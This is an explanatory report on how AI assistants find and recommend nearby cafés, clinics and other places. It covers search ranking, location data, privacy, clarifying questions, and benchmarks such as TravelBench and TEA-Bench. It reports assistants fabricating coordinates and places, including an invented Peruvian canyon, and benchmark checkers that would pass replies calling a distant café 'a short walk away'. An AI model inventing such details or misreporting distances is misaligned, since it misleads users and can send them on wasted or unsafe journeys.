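Live search doesn't necessarily bring in more places. In the US study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna without search never named 91.1% of the restaurants around a neighbourhood, even after requests from 320 fictional users. With web search, that share didn't fall significantly in any of the five cities, and it rose in three. Each answer had only ten names, so some omissions were unavoidable, and the lack of improvement with search is more informative than the 91.1% figure.

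### Why "best of" lists favour distant places

The writer of a "best of" list picks the best cafés in a city for readers who could be anywhere in it. In the made-up city with 1,000 cafés, a top-ten list chosen without regard to location has only about an 11% chance of including at least one of the 12 within walking distance of the user. Real lists probably concentrate on central districts, which raises the chance for a user staying there and lowers it for one in a suburb.

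AI search engines rely heavily on ranked lists. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) analysed 149,912 citations and found that ranked lists made up 35.7% of citations to articles and similar pages. Engines also reuse the same list in answers to many different prompts. The paper mentions lists of software and running shoes, but engines could easily use lists of cafés in the same way, because one list can give the model ten names, while a café's own page gives it only one.

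The mix of sources varies by subject. According to *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), 92.1% of the sources in AI search results about consumer electronics in the United States were independent reviewers and publishers, not manufacturers' own sites. For Bali, Pitenin found that the most-cited website belonged to a venue, Finns Beach Club, with 5.3% of citations, followed by 3.9% for The Honeycombers, a site that publishes lists of places to go, and 2.3% for TripAdvisor. A venue's own site can therefore be cited more often than sites that list places, although a large beach club is not typical of small cafés.

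The places an assistant finds also depend on which search product supplies the pages. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) compared ordinary Google results, AI Overviews and Gemini on 11,500 queries. Ordinary search was more likely to return popular, government or educational websites, while the AI products were more likely to return content owned by Google. A café that ranks well in ordinary Google results may therefore not rank as well in an assistant's search.

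Chatbots also pick up a preference for famous places in training. Afar's *If You're Using AI to Plan Your Travel* points out that they have absorbed so many "best of" lists that they tend to suggest the most obvious places. Chen and colleagues found evidence of this preference when they gave models a list of 100 real restaurants to choose from. Across 320 users, a model on average never chose 41.5% of the restaurants on its list. The number of Yelp reviews was about 14 times as strong a predictor of whether a model chose a restaurant as the Yelp rating was.

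The lists contained only names and addresses, so the models couldn't see how many reviews a restaurant had. They probably recognised the popular ones from their training data, or picked up clues from the names. All five models ignored the same 18.8% of the restaurants, compared with the 2.0% expected if each had chosen independently. Asking a second assistant therefore helps less than someone looking for an obscure café nearby might expect.

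### How local search weighs distance

Web ranking orders pages, and a page about the city's best cafés has no distance from the user. Local search, the kind used in Google Maps, orders businesses, and each business has a location. Google defines the three main factors in its local ranking as follows:

- **Relevance** is how well a business's profile matches the search.
- **Distance** is how far the business is from the person searching.
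- **Prominence** is how well known the business is, judged partly by how many websites link to it and how many reviews it has.

Google keeps the details of how it ranks local businesses confidential, but distance is not a fixed limit, so a business farther away can rank above a closer one. That often suits someone with a car, but is much less likely to suit someone who asked for a place within a ten-minute walk.

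A simple score shows the problem. Suppose a system gives every café marks from 0 to 1 for relevance, prominence and proximity, where a higher proximity means a shorter distance, and adds them up as follows:

score = 0.5 × relevance + 0.3 × prominence + w × proximity

The weight w determines how much proximity counts. All the numbers here are illustrative and don't come from Google or any other company.

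| | Café A | Café B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the user | 300 m | 6 km |
| Relevance | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Prominence | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Proximity | 0.9 | 0 |
| Score without proximity (w = 0) | 0.46 | **0.72** |
| Score with proximity (w = 0.2) | 0.64 | **0.72** |
| Result with a ten-minute walking limit | **Selected** | Excluded |

If the score ignores proximity, café B ranks well above café A, even though B is more than an hour's walk away. A proximity weight of 0.2 raises A's score from 0.46 to 0.64, but B still ranks higher because it is much better known. With these weights, A is selected only if there is a hard limit on distance.

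A larger weight could also put A ahead. A needs 0.46 + 0.9w to be more than 0.72, so any w above about 0.29 is enough. But if B had the maximum scores for relevance and prominence, w would have to be above 0.38. A weight large enough to keep one distant café out of first place may therefore be too small to keep out another, whereas a walking limit excludes both. A large weight also favours the nearest cafés even though the user would be happy with any café within ten minutes.

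Hard limits also cause problems. A ten-minute limit excludes an outstanding café eleven minutes away, and it may leave no cafés at all. If the assistant has the wrong starting point, the limit removes cafés that the user could have walked to. An assistant can deal with the first two problems by telling the user that nothing suitable is within ten minutes and offering the nearest alternative.

### Soft and hard limits in Google's services

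Google's *Text Search (New)* describes a location bias, which favours an area but can still return places outside it, and a location restriction, which returns only places inside the area. By default, the service ranks results for a search such as "vegetarian food" by relevance, but developers can choose to rank them by distance.

The restriction in Text Search has to be a rectangle. If the rectangle just encloses a circle with a radius of 800 metres around the user, its corners are about 1,130 metres away, so the search can still return cafés that are too far away.

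Developers also have to turn on some of the other limits. They can ask Google for cafés only, but unless they also choose strict filtering, the results may include other kinds of business. Another setting returns only places that are open at the time of the search. With these settings off, an assistant may get results that are close enough but are closed or the wrong kind of business.

According to Google's *Method* reference page, a related service, Nearby Search, requires a search area, such as a circle around the user, and returns only places inside it. It returns at most 20 places and ranks them by popularity unless the developer asks for distance. If there are 60 cafés inside the circle, the 20 most popular could exclude café A, although it is only 300 metres away. All 20 would be inside the circle, so the user would not be sent too far but might miss the most suitable café.

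Pitenin had to work around this maximum to list the venues in Bali. Whenever a search returned exactly 20 places, Pitenin divided the area into four smaller circles and searched each one, down to a radius of 130 metres. The full list took 760 requests. An assistant answering one question is unlikely to make that many, so its list of "all the cafés within a ten-minute walk" may include only the 20 best-known ones.

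The walking limit also has to come before any cut by score. If a search engine first keeps only the 20 highest-scoring results, café A may already be gone when the assistant applies the limit.

### When the answer is faithful to a poor source

Next, the model reads what the search returned, which may be very little. Wu and colleagues built a search tool that returned at most five results, each with only a title, a short extract and a link. Even if the model reads the full page and reports it accurately, the page may be wrong.

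In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) measured the quality of sources separately from how faithfully the assistants' answers followed them. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had already debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They presented each claim to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat in six ways, sometimes as a person checking the claim and sometimes as one who believed it. Each assistant therefore had 600 conversations, all with web search on.

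The researchers looked up the cited websites in Media Bias/Fact Check, a database of ratings for about 8,000 sites, and added categories such as government sites and fact-checkers. They then used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to split each answer into single factual statements and judge whether the cited pages supported them.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
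| Average number of sources per conversation | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Rated sources that were credible | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
| Rated sources that were not credible | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Statements supported by any cited source | 82.8% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 74.1% |
| Statements supported by credible sources | 77.3% | 75.5% | 81.1% | 71.6% |

GPT-5 and Perplexity were almost equally faithful to their sources, but GPT-5's sources were credible much less often. Measuring faithfulness alone would not have shown this difference. Qwen Chat rarely cited sources that were not credible, but when it did, they supported about 60% of the statements in the answer. Such an answer can mislead the reader even if most of its statements have citations.

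The gap was especially wide on local issues, where GPT-5's sources supported 82.7% of its statements but credible sources supported only 63.9%. Part of the gap may come from the database, which has no rating for many small sites and probably wouldn't have one for a café's own website. The study also used only one model as its judge and chose subjects with a lot of deliberate misinformation, so its percentages don't carry over to café recommendations. A poor source about a café is more likely to be an old directory or an advertisement than propaganda.

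### Mapbox's comparison with location data

Mapbox compared web search with its own location data in tests of GPT-5.5. This is a vendor's test of its own product, but Mapbox published the scripts and acknowledged several limits.

One test covered 26 places whose addresses two independent databases had confirmed. With web search, the model's address matched the official record in about 65% of cases. Its coordinates were typically about 270 metres from the US Census Bureau's, roughly a three-minute walk. The model gave coordinates for every place at first, but when Mapbox told it to give them only if a source stated them, it gave them for 38%. The model had probably made up many of the other coordinates (attribute fabrication), since web pages usually give an address but not coordinates.

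Mapbox didn't test its own coordinates the same way. It argues that they come directly from its records and that matching places by name would mostly measure confusion between similar names. The figures are therefore evidence of a weakness in web search, but they don't show how much more accurate Mapbox is.

Web search did better with famous places. The model correctly ranked three New York landmarks by walking time from Grand Central Terminal. It took its figure of about ten minutes for the Empire State Building from the building's own marketing page, while Mapbox's router gave 15. For less famous places, there may be no page to copy from. In the Afar article, Perplexity called the walk from Prince's Paisley Park studio near Minneapolis to a restaurant "short", but Google Maps gave 38 minutes, along a busy highway.

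Web search also gives the model more text to read than Mapbox does. A request for ten coffee shops near Pike Place Market in Seattle used about 20,000 input tokens (words or parts of words) with web search and about 1,900 with Mapbox. In the longer input, the model can more easily miss a line saying that a café has closed.

Mapbox acknowledges that its records don't cover matters of taste, such as which taco restaurant is best. For those requests, it recommends using web search to find candidates and then location data to check each one. The check would rule out café B, which is 6 kilometres away, but it wouldn't find café A if the web search had missed it, because location data used this way can only remove candidates. For someone on foot, it would be better to list the cafés within ten minutes' walk first and then search the web to find out which are quiet.

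## What the assistant knows about the person asking

An assistant needs to know the user's starting point to list the cafés within ten minutes' walk, but often it knows only the city. It may also not know whether the user has a pushchair, a wheelchair or a car, and a café that suits one of these users may be useless to another.

### How an assistant learns where someone is

| Source of the location | Usual precision | Typical failure |
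|---|---|---|
| Address or landmark in the request | A building or street corner | The name fits several places |
| Device location | From a few metres to a rough area, depending on the settings | The user hasn't shared it, or shares only a rough area |
| Estimate from the internet address | City, state or country | The connection appears to come from another city |
| Saved memory or account details | From a city to a home address | The user is somewhere else today |
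| Value set by a developer | City, region, country and time zone | The value is missing or wrong |

A typed address can be the best of these because it gives the place where the user wants to start. A phone can't detect that place if it is, for example, a hotel the user will reach this evening.

ChatGPT doesn't receive the device's location unless the user shares it, and OpenAI says this sharing is off by default. OpenAI also says phone users may be able to share an approximate location while keeping the precise one private, so ChatGPT may have only a rough area even when sharing is on. Without the device's location, ChatGPT may estimate the country, state or city from the user's internet address. A VPN, which sends traffic through a server elsewhere, can make that estimate wrong.

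Google's privacy notice for the Gemini apps lists similar sources: the general area from the device, the internet address, or the home or work address in the user's Google account (Google, 2026). *Location Data Collection and Sharing*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, adds that Gemini always collects location data and that precise location comes from the device.

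A saved home address works well until the user travels. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu et al., 2025) includes a sample record of a user who lives in Shijiazhuang, China, but is asking from Anhui province, more than 500 km to the south. An assistant that relied on the saved city would search in the wrong province.

Developers who build apps on these models can supply a location themselves, but the search tools of OpenAI and Anthropic accept only an approximate one. OpenAI's *Class*, a reference page for its software library, describes the location type as "always approximate", and Anthropic also labels it "approximate". A developer who knows the exact position could still write the coordinates into the prompt.

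Leaving the location out can be worse than giving a rough one. In the forum thread *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a developer asked GPT-5.5 "What country am I in?" without supplying a location. With web search available, the model answered that the user was in the United States, even though it hadn't searched. It quoted an instruction, not written by the developer, that placed the user there. Someone replied that this was expected behaviour and that developers should set the location explicitly. The developer answered that many apps don't know where their users are, and found that an empty location marked "approximate" removed the default. This is one developer's report, but it suggests that a Londoner who asks for a café in Richmond, using an app that supplies no location, could get one in Virginia.

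An assistant that has exact coordinates can still suggest a place too far away. In September 2025, *Using Maps in AI Assistants* gave five assistants the coordinates of two points in Belgrade, about 2.7 km apart in a straight line, and asked for a route with a pharmacy on the way. ChatGPT, which had no working map tool in that test, suggested a pharmacy 5 km from them.

### Why a city is too coarse for a ten-minute walk

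Suppose the assistant knows only that the user is in San Francisco, so it measures from the city centre. The user may be up to u metres from that point, and a café is r metres from it. The straight-line distance between the user and the café could then be as much as r + u. If walking routes are k times as long as the straight line, the assistant can be sure that the café is within a walking limit of L metres only if

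k(r + u) ≤ L

The assistant can rule out the café as too far away only if r − u > L. A ten-minute walk at 5 km/h gives L = 833 metres. The results below use k = 1.2, a little above Boeing's average for Chicago.

| Possible error in the user's position (u) | Cafés the assistant can accept | Cafés it can reject |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m, from a phone | Within 670 m of the assumed point | Beyond 850 m |
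| 100 m, from a landmark | Within 590 m | Beyond 930 m |
| 500 m, from a small neighbourhood | Within 190 m | Beyond 1.3 km |
| 5 km, from a city | None | Beyond 5.8 km |

An assistant can use a routing tool to check whether a borderline place is close enough, but the tool needs a starting point, such as the phone's position. If the assistant knows only the user's city, it can't confirm that even a café at the exact centre is close enough, because the user may be 5 km away.

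Guessing the user's location works badly too. San Francisco has about 121 square kilometres of land, and at these settings a ten-minute walk covers an area of about 1.5 square kilometres. If the user is equally likely to be anywhere in the city, a café in the centre has about a 1% chance of being within a ten-minute walk. The true chance is probably higher because real users gather in busy districts, but the assistant still has no basis for writing "eight minutes' walk".

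OpenAI advises users who get results for the wrong area to add a city, neighbourhood or postal code, which should bring the search to the right part of town. But for a ten-minute limit, a landmark is much better than a neighbourhood, as the table shows.

### Keeping an exact location private

People have good reasons to withhold their precise location. It can reveal where they live, work, worship or see a doctor, and in a chat it appears alongside whatever else they have written. Companies can also use it for purposes other than answering the request. Google says it uses location information across its services to show ads and to spot unusual activity, such as a sign-in from a new city.

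OpenAI says that ChatGPT doesn't store the precise location separately from the conversation and its context, and removes it from maps in the chat history. But the nearby places named in the answer stay in the history until the user deletes them. Three cafés that are one, two and four minutes away could identify a street corner almost as well as coordinates. ChatGPT may also share the location with companies that supply business listings or weather reports. OpenAI says it limits what it shares and doesn't send search providers the user's IP address or account information.

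The precautions that Cheng and colleagues took with user data from Amap, a Chinese map service, suggest how revealing such data can be. Before releasing any of it, they removed company addresses, number plates and the exact addresses of places that users often visited. They then replaced specific places with categories, and people checked all 500 user profiles by hand.

A user can often get a good answer without sharing an exact position. Someone who is three minutes' walk from a station can ask for cafés within seven minutes of the station. Every café on a correct list will be within ten minutes of the user, who could walk there via the station. However, the search covers only about half the area within ten minutes of the user (0.7² = 0.49), so it may miss a café that is five minutes from the user in the direction away from the station.

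A typed landmark also stays in the chat history, and someone who always types the same station reveals roughly where they live. The station is still less revealing than a home address because thousands of people use it. People can also share their device's location only once, an option OpenAI says the browser or phone may offer.

### Conditions the user doesn't mention

Someone who asks for a café "nearby" seldom adds that they are on foot, though this affects which cafés they can reach. In ten minutes, a person walking at 5 km/h covers 830 metres. With a small child, they might walk at perhaps 3 km/h and cover 500 metres, which reduces the area they can reach to about a third. A driver averaging 30 km/h covers 5 km and can reach an area 36 times as large as the walker's. An assistant that assumes the user has a car will therefore find many "nearby" cafés that a walker can't reasonably get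 to.

The assistant can sometimes work out the person's circumstances. It can tell from "Our four-year-old is hungry" that there is a child, and a request made during navigation suggests a car. The sample record from Cheng and colleagues includes the distance to the driver's destination, the speed limits ahead and the number of traffic lights left. Most requests to a general assistant come with no such clues.

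At night, the time of arrival matters as much as the distance. A café that is open at 9.50 pm and closes at ten is no use to someone ten minutes away. The assistant also needs the right time zone, so a wrong location can lead it to recommend a closed café. A person without a car has to get home too, perhaps after the last bus. Keeping to well-lit streets can make the walk to a café longer than the ten-minute limit.

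Limited mobility is harder to handle because a question about it may be unwelcome. The assistant can describe the route instead. If it mentions a flight of steps, a wheelchair user, a parent with a pushchair or someone with a bad knee can decide whether to go without explaining why. The assistant can do this only if the map shows the steps.

### When to ask, and when to assume

The instructions that Cheng and colleagues gave to assistants contain a sensible rule. An assistant may ask a question only if all of these are true:

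- without the information, the answer would be unusable or very likely wrong
- neither the context nor a reasonable default can supply it
- the question bears directly on the request.

For the quiet vegetarian café, a question about the starting point passes this test if the assistant knows only the city. Questions about the time, means of travel and budget fail. "Now" is a reasonable default for the time, and the user asked for a walk. The user didn't mention a budget, and the assistant can find a suitable café without knowing it.

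The choice also depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the chance that an assumption is wrong, L the time lost if it is, and q the time it takes the user to answer a question. If the assistant states its assumption, let n be the chance that the user would notice a mistake and correct it before leaving, which also takes time q. The expected costs are:

- asking: q
- assuming without saying so: pL
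- assuming and saying so: p[nq + (1 − n)L]

As a hypothetical example, say an assumption has a 20% chance of being wrong, a wasted trip takes 30 minutes, and answering a question takes 15 seconds. Making the assumption without telling the user would waste six minutes on average, so asking is far better. Stating the assumption is better than asking only if about 97% of users would notice a mistake, which is why a missing starting point is worth asking about. If a wrong assumption would waste only a minute, stating it would be better than asking even if most users missed the mistake.

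These calculations leave out how irritating it is to answer several questions in a row. Someone standing in the rain would probably prefer an imperfect list right away. The calculations also ignore that each answer tells the assistant more about the user.

An assistant can also offer options at different travel times, such as one café five minutes away, another ten minutes away and a better one a short bus ride away. This works well when the assistant knows the starting point but not how far the user is willing to go. It makes the answer longer, and every option needs a reliable travel time.

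Cheng and colleagues give the example of a driver in Handan who needed to charge an electric car on the way to the railway station. The assistant offered a charging station 1.19 km away, rated 2.7 out of 5, and another 2.03 km away, rated 4.7. The driver chose the nearer one. Handan has two railway stations that the driver could have meant, and the assistant could not safely assume either one, so it asked which before planning the rest of the trip.

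### TravelBench: a test of when to ask

The Handan trip comes from TravelBench, the benchmark that Cheng and colleagues built from real requests to Amap, most of them about finding places or planning trips. It has 500 requests that an assistant should be able to handle without asking the user a question, 500 that require at least one question, and 100 that the assistant can't carry out. The assistant has ten tools, including place search, routing and web search. It usually receives the user's location, but not their profile, which may include whether they have children or own a car and how they prefer to travel. A language model plays the user and reveals these details only if the assistant asks.

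Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades each conversation from 1 to 5 on planning, use of information, presentation and, where questions are needed, interaction with the user. Its instructions treat some errors as serious:

- inventing the coordinates, city or search radius that a tool needs
- stating that a place is within some distance before any tool has located it
- giving a travel time or distance that no tool returned.

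The grader also takes marks off for needless questions, especially if a tool could have found the answer. In one failed conversation, a user wanted a plan for a trip from Foshan to Dali. The assistant looked up trains and flights, then the user said they wanted to drive, which takes about 17 hours. The assistant never asked for a departure date and planned as if the trip began that day. It got 3 out of 5 for both planning and interaction.

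The score for a conversation is

score = 100 × (m − 1)/4 × c/5 × (1 − e/t)

Here m is the average grade, c is a second check that lowers about 3% of scores, and e is the number of faulty tool calls out of t. A call is faulty if it breaks the tool's format. Invented coordinates in the right format don't count as faulty, so only the grader can catch them. An assistant with the lowest grade for interaction and full marks for everything else would still score 75.

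| Model | No question needed | Question needed | Impossible requests recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.3 | 82.8 | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.8 | 71.3 | 80.0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 82.6 | 62.6 | 83.7% |
| Kimi-K2-0925 | 61.6 | 50.0 | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9 | 35.7 | 83.7% |

All eight of the larger models did worse on requests that required asking the user a question, and DeepSeek-R1's score fell by more than half. These requests also tended to need more tool calls, so not all of the gap comes from poor questions. GPT-5.1's score fell only slightly, but this may overstate how well it handles such requests. Cheng and colleagues labelled a request "question needed" if GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash both asked something in all three trial runs, so GPT-5.1 had already asked questions on the requests in this group. People agreed with the label for 95 of 100 sampled requests.

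The scores in the column for impossible requests can also be misleading. That part of the test contains only impossible requests, so a model that gave up every time would score 100%. The small model Llama 3.2 3B recognised 90.3% of the impossible requests but scored under 6 on each of the other two parts.

TravelBench doesn't separately count places that were too far away or otherwise unsuitable. The grader sees the conversation but not the hidden profile, so if an assistant recommends a cocktail bar to a parent with a toddler without ever asking about children, the grader may miss the mistake. The benchmark also can't reliably check whether a place exists. When an assistant made a tool call that had no stored response, a language model simulated a plausible one based on similar calls. Only 23% of GPT-5.1's calls in the "question needed" group matched a stored response. Its overall score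 was almost the same with live tools, 74.9 against 75.0, so the simulated responses probably didn't distort the scores much. But an assistant could still get full marks for accurately reporting a place that was invented in a simulated response.

### TEA-Bench: suggestions for someone who is upset

An assistant that comforts people may also suggest a park or a café. *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in 81 situations, such as losing a job. Each situation had a local time and real coordinates, and a language model played the user. The assistants had either no tools or 31 tools covering maps, weather, news, music, Wikipedia and Reddit, but not general web search. One tool returned the user's location. Under the test's instructions, assistants could use it without permission, whereas ChatGPT needs permission by default.

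An automatic checker searched each reply for concrete facts, such as a named place, and marked the reply as hallucinated if it couldn't trace them to something the user had said or a tool had returned. The next table shows the share of factual replies marked as hallucinated, averaged over conversations, for five of the models.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2% | 31.4% |
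| Qwen-Plus | 68.8% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 62.5% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.0% | 18.4% |

The hallucination rate fell for all nine models, partly because of how hallucination is defined. If a model without tools correctly suggests a real café nearby, the suggestion counts as a hallucination because neither the user nor a tool mentioned the café. The same suggestion passes when the model has a map tool. The figures therefore measure how often a reply has no source in the conversation, which can include replies that name real places.

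There is no separate count of real but unsuitable places. The checker's instructions explicitly allow vague phrases such as "a short walk away", and allow an assistant to call a park quiet, as long as a tool has returned the place. So if the map tool returned a noisy café 3 km away, an assistant could describe it as quiet and a short walk away and still pass. A suggestion to visit a park at midnight would also pass if the tool had returned the park.

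The simulated user is unlikely to notice such mistakes. It has the name of its location but no map, and its instructions are to question a detail only after the checker has flagged one. Sui and colleagues also score whether the user accepts the assistant's suggestions, but a user who doesn't know that a café is 3 km away has no reason to refuse it.

TEA-Bench does cover one unstated condition, which is whether the person wants a suggestion at all. Half of the conversations involved users who like practical advice, and the other half involved users who first want someone to listen. Access to tools raised the average quality of support from all nine models for the practical users, but lowered it from five models for those who wanted a listener first. Sui and colleagues suggest that weaker models pushed tool-based recommendations at people who weren't ready for them.

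The benchmark already contains most of the data needed for a distance check. Sui and colleagues released 365 of the better conversations, chosen partly because the checker had found no hallucinations in them. A researcher could calculate the walking distance from the user's coordinates to every place named in these conversations. Since nearly all of these places should trace back to a map or another source, the share beyond a reasonable walk would be a fairly direct estimate of d, the share of real places that are too far away. There might be few named places to check, because the instructions limited replies to 30 words and many replies probably mention "a nearby park" without naming it.

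## Recommendations in remote and poorly documented areas

A café 20 kilometres away is a poor recommendation in San Francisco, but in a desert it may be the nearest one. A tester who looked only at distance would mark both answers wrong. When an assistant sends someone to a remote area, there are three cases to separate:

| What the assistant recommends | Is it an error? | What a good answer would do |
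|---|---|---|
| An invented place in a remote area | Yes, a fabrication | Name a real place or say that it found none |
| A real but remote place, when the user wanted something near and a suitable place is nearer | Yes, a distance failure | Name the nearer place |
| A distant place that is the nearest suitable one | No, if the answer states the distance | Name it and say how far away it is |

To tell a distance failure from a correct but distant recommendation, a tester needs to compare the user's distance to the recommended place with their distance to the nearest place that meets the request. The difference is how much farther than necessary the user would travel. If the assistant recommends a clinic 19 km away and another suitable one is 2 km away, the difference is 17 km. If no suitable clinic is nearer, the difference is zero, but the answer still has to mention the 19 km because someone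 without a car may be unable to go.

Long distances are normal where places are sparse. If cafés are scattered at random, with ρ of them per square kilometre, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one is

1 / (2√ρ)

If cafés are scattered at random, the nearest one is on average 500 metres away where there is one per square kilometre, and 5 km away, or an hour's walk, where there is one per 100 square kilometres. Even an assistant that always chose the nearest café would therefore suggest places that are too far away more often in the countryside than in a city.

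### An invented canyon and invented hot springs

In September 2025, the BBC reported that two tourists in Peru had set off for the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which doesn't exist. *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026), citing the BBC, reports that they had paid about €140 to reach a remote rural road, and that a local guide overheard them and stopped them from going on. The guide, Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, told the BBC that they had shown him a screenshot describing the canyon. According to ZME Science's *Why trusting AI to plan your vacation could be a total disaster*, he said the name combined two places that had nothing to do with the description.

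We don't know which assistant it was or whether it had searched the web. Mugglehead's *Getting AI bots to plan your next trip could be dangerous* calls the chatbot "unspecified". Futurism's *AI Endangering Tourists by Sending Them to Nonexistent Landmarks in Hazardous Locations* includes a quotation from the guide that names ChatGPT, but only in words that an editor added in brackets. The case is therefore not evidence for or against search.

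The blogger fialka, who wrote *AI didn't ruin your trip, you did*, asked the BBC's journalist about the story and learned that it came from Gongora Meza's own account, with no further proof. Gongora Meza runs a trekking company, so he has a commercial reason to warn people against travelling without a guide. That doesn't make the story false, and fialka finds it easy to believe that an AI would invent the canyon.

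Web search would not necessarily prevent this kind of error. In July 2025, the website of an Australian company, Tasmania Tours, published an article listing Weldborough Hot Springs among the seven best hot springs experiences in Tasmania. Weldborough, a village about 45 km from the nearest sizeable town, has never had hot springs. The company's owner blamed a marketing contractor that used AI. By January 2026, according to Saueurs, visitors had been turning up for months, including a group of 24 drivers who had made a detour.

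Saueurs doesn't report that any assistant repeated the claim, but one with web search could easily have passed on the fabrication from a tour company's page without inventing anything itself. A false article about hot springs in central Paris would compete with thousands of accurate pages about the area, but there may be no page stating that a small village has no hot springs.

### What search adds where little is online

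Choudhary and colleagues cite earlier research finding that models hallucinate more about regions less represented in their training data. In VOYGR's benchmark, prompts about the United States and Western Europe scored only 1 to 3 points higher on average than prompts about the rest of the world, though the gap was much larger for restaurant reservations. Famous places elsewhere can still score well, and prompts about the Grand Bazaar in Istanbul and the Ghibli Museum in Japan scored above 98 out of 100. VOYGR attributes the gap to data coverage rather than geography.

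Search should help most with places that a model learned little about in training, but only if somebody has put the information online and the search engine has indexed it. In *LocalBench*, Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2025) tested this with 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. One sample question is which city programme in Broomfield, Colorado, was in its contract phase in March 2024. The researchers took the answers from official statistics, local newspapers and local Reddit discussions, and they note that search engines rarely index such sources comprehensively.

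| Correct answers (%) | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, non-numerical questions | 47.0 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, non-numerical questions | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4.1, numerical questions | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, numerical questions | 12.8 | 12.8 |

Search made GPT-4.1 considerably worse on the non-numerical questions. It answered all of them without search and 92.9% with it. The unanswered questions explain only part of the drop, because only about 38% of the answers it gave with search were right. Gemini gained 4.3 points from search compared with the same model without it. Gao and colleagues report a gain of 13.6 points, but that figure matches a comparison with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

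These are 2025 models, and answering a question about a city programme is harder than finding a café. Gao and colleagues don't give separate scores for rural counties. For the numerical questions, they left out every county with missing statistics, which probably removed some of the least documented ones.

Poorly documented areas exist within cities too. Even when Chen and colleagues gave models a list of real restaurants to choose from, the models overlooked far more of them in some neighbourhoods than in others.

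### Birdeye's test in Illinois

The most direct comparison of urban and rural requests is Birdeye's *AI vs. traditional search* (2025). Birdeye sells software for managing business listings and reviews. Three weeks after publishing the test, it launched a product that helps companies appear in AI answers, so it benefits if companies worry about errors in those answers.

Near Media's *Search Beats AI, Google 'Gaslighting,' Double Pack, GBP Slackers* describes Birdeye's comparison of nine services: Google, Bing, Yelp, ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The test used 2,400 "near me" prompts for dentists, healthcare, restaurants and self-storage in urban, suburban and rural parts of Illinois. Google and Bing performed best, with nearly equal results. Yelp and ChatGPT followed, also close together, and DeepSeek came last. The assistants listed businesses that were invented,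 closed, in the wrong category or too far away. Near Media reports that the search engines made none of these errors.

By area type, the findings were:

- **Urban:** ChatGPT, the best of the assistants, gave results in the right location.
- **Suburban:** Birdeye says that assistants were less accurate than in cities.
- **Rural:** Birdeye describes the same problem, and Near Media says that ChatGPT struggled in more remote places.

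Birdeye's public account doesn't include error rates for these areas. A heatmap grades the severity of each assistant's errors from 1 to 5 but doesn't show how many recommendations were wrong. The samples may also have been small. If the 2,400 prompts are the total for all nine services, and Birdeye divided them evenly, each service answered about 89 per area type.

Birdeye plausibly attributes this to rural areas having fewer reviews and listings for the models to use. Rural businesses are also farther apart, so even a perfect assistant would recommend more distant ones. But Google and Bing didn't return businesses that were too remote, so at least some of the assistants' distant suggestions were probably errors rather than the nearest places available.

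Among the assistants, ChatGPT usually named the closest businesses, but it returned 40% fewer listings than Google and Bing. Listing fewer businesses can by itself lower the average distance. For example, if dentists are scattered at random, the six nearest are on average about a fifth closer than the ten nearest.

One of Birdeye's charts has an extreme value for DeepSeek on the prompt "Urgent care in Decatur". Birdeye doesn't explain it, but Alabama and Georgia also have Decaturs, hundreds of kilometres from the one in Illinois. If DeepSeek chose the wrong Decatur, the ambiguous name caused the error, not a lack of data about rural Illinois. Birdeye also reports no comparison of the same assistant with and without search, so its test can't show whether search made distances better or worse.

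### When the nearest clinic is far away

Olorunfemi, Rashid and Khashayar (2026), in *A Multilingual AI-Driven Conversational System for Cervical Cancer Awareness and Risk Assessment*, describe an app that answers questions about cervical cancer and finds places that may offer screening. The clinic finder doesn't use web search. It takes the user's coordinates and looks up hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices in OpenStreetMap, normally within 20 km. It then gives each one a score, which works out as

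score = 0.8 − 0.4 × (distance / search radius) + 0.2 × k

where k is 1 if the map record contains a relevant word, such as one related to gynaecology or cancer, and 0 otherwise.

At the normal radius, a relevant word counts as much as 10 km of distance. The app would therefore rank a clinic 10 km away whose record includes "gynaecology" above a general clinic 1 km away. This is reasonable if the general clinic doesn't offer screening, but if it does and its record omits this, the user travels 9 km farther than necessary.

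The researchers tested the finder at 30 simulated locations. The average straight-line distance to the top-ranked facility was 3.2 km in urban locations and 18.6 km in rural ones. All the rural locations were in Mexico and the urban ones were in Nigeria and the United Kingdom, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the countries. Walking 18.6 km at 5 km/h would take more than three and a half hours, even on a straight path.

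Some rural users would have had much farther to go. The rural distances averaged 18.6 km with a standard deviation of 9.4 km, which is impossible if every facility was within 20 km, so the search radius must have been wider for some locations. A wider radius also gives the relevant word more weight. With a 40 km radius, the word counts as much as 20 km of distance.

A clinic 18.6 km away is a correct recommendation if no nearer one offers screening, and the app displays distances. But Olorunfemi and colleagues didn't measure the distance to the nearest suitable clinic, so we can't tell from their results how often this was true. They checked the top three facilities for each location against websites, health registers and telephone directories, and found that 87% offered gynaecological or screening services. They didn't phone or visit the facilities to confirm the map records. A user could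 waste a journey on one of the other 13%, or on a clinic that had closed or moved.

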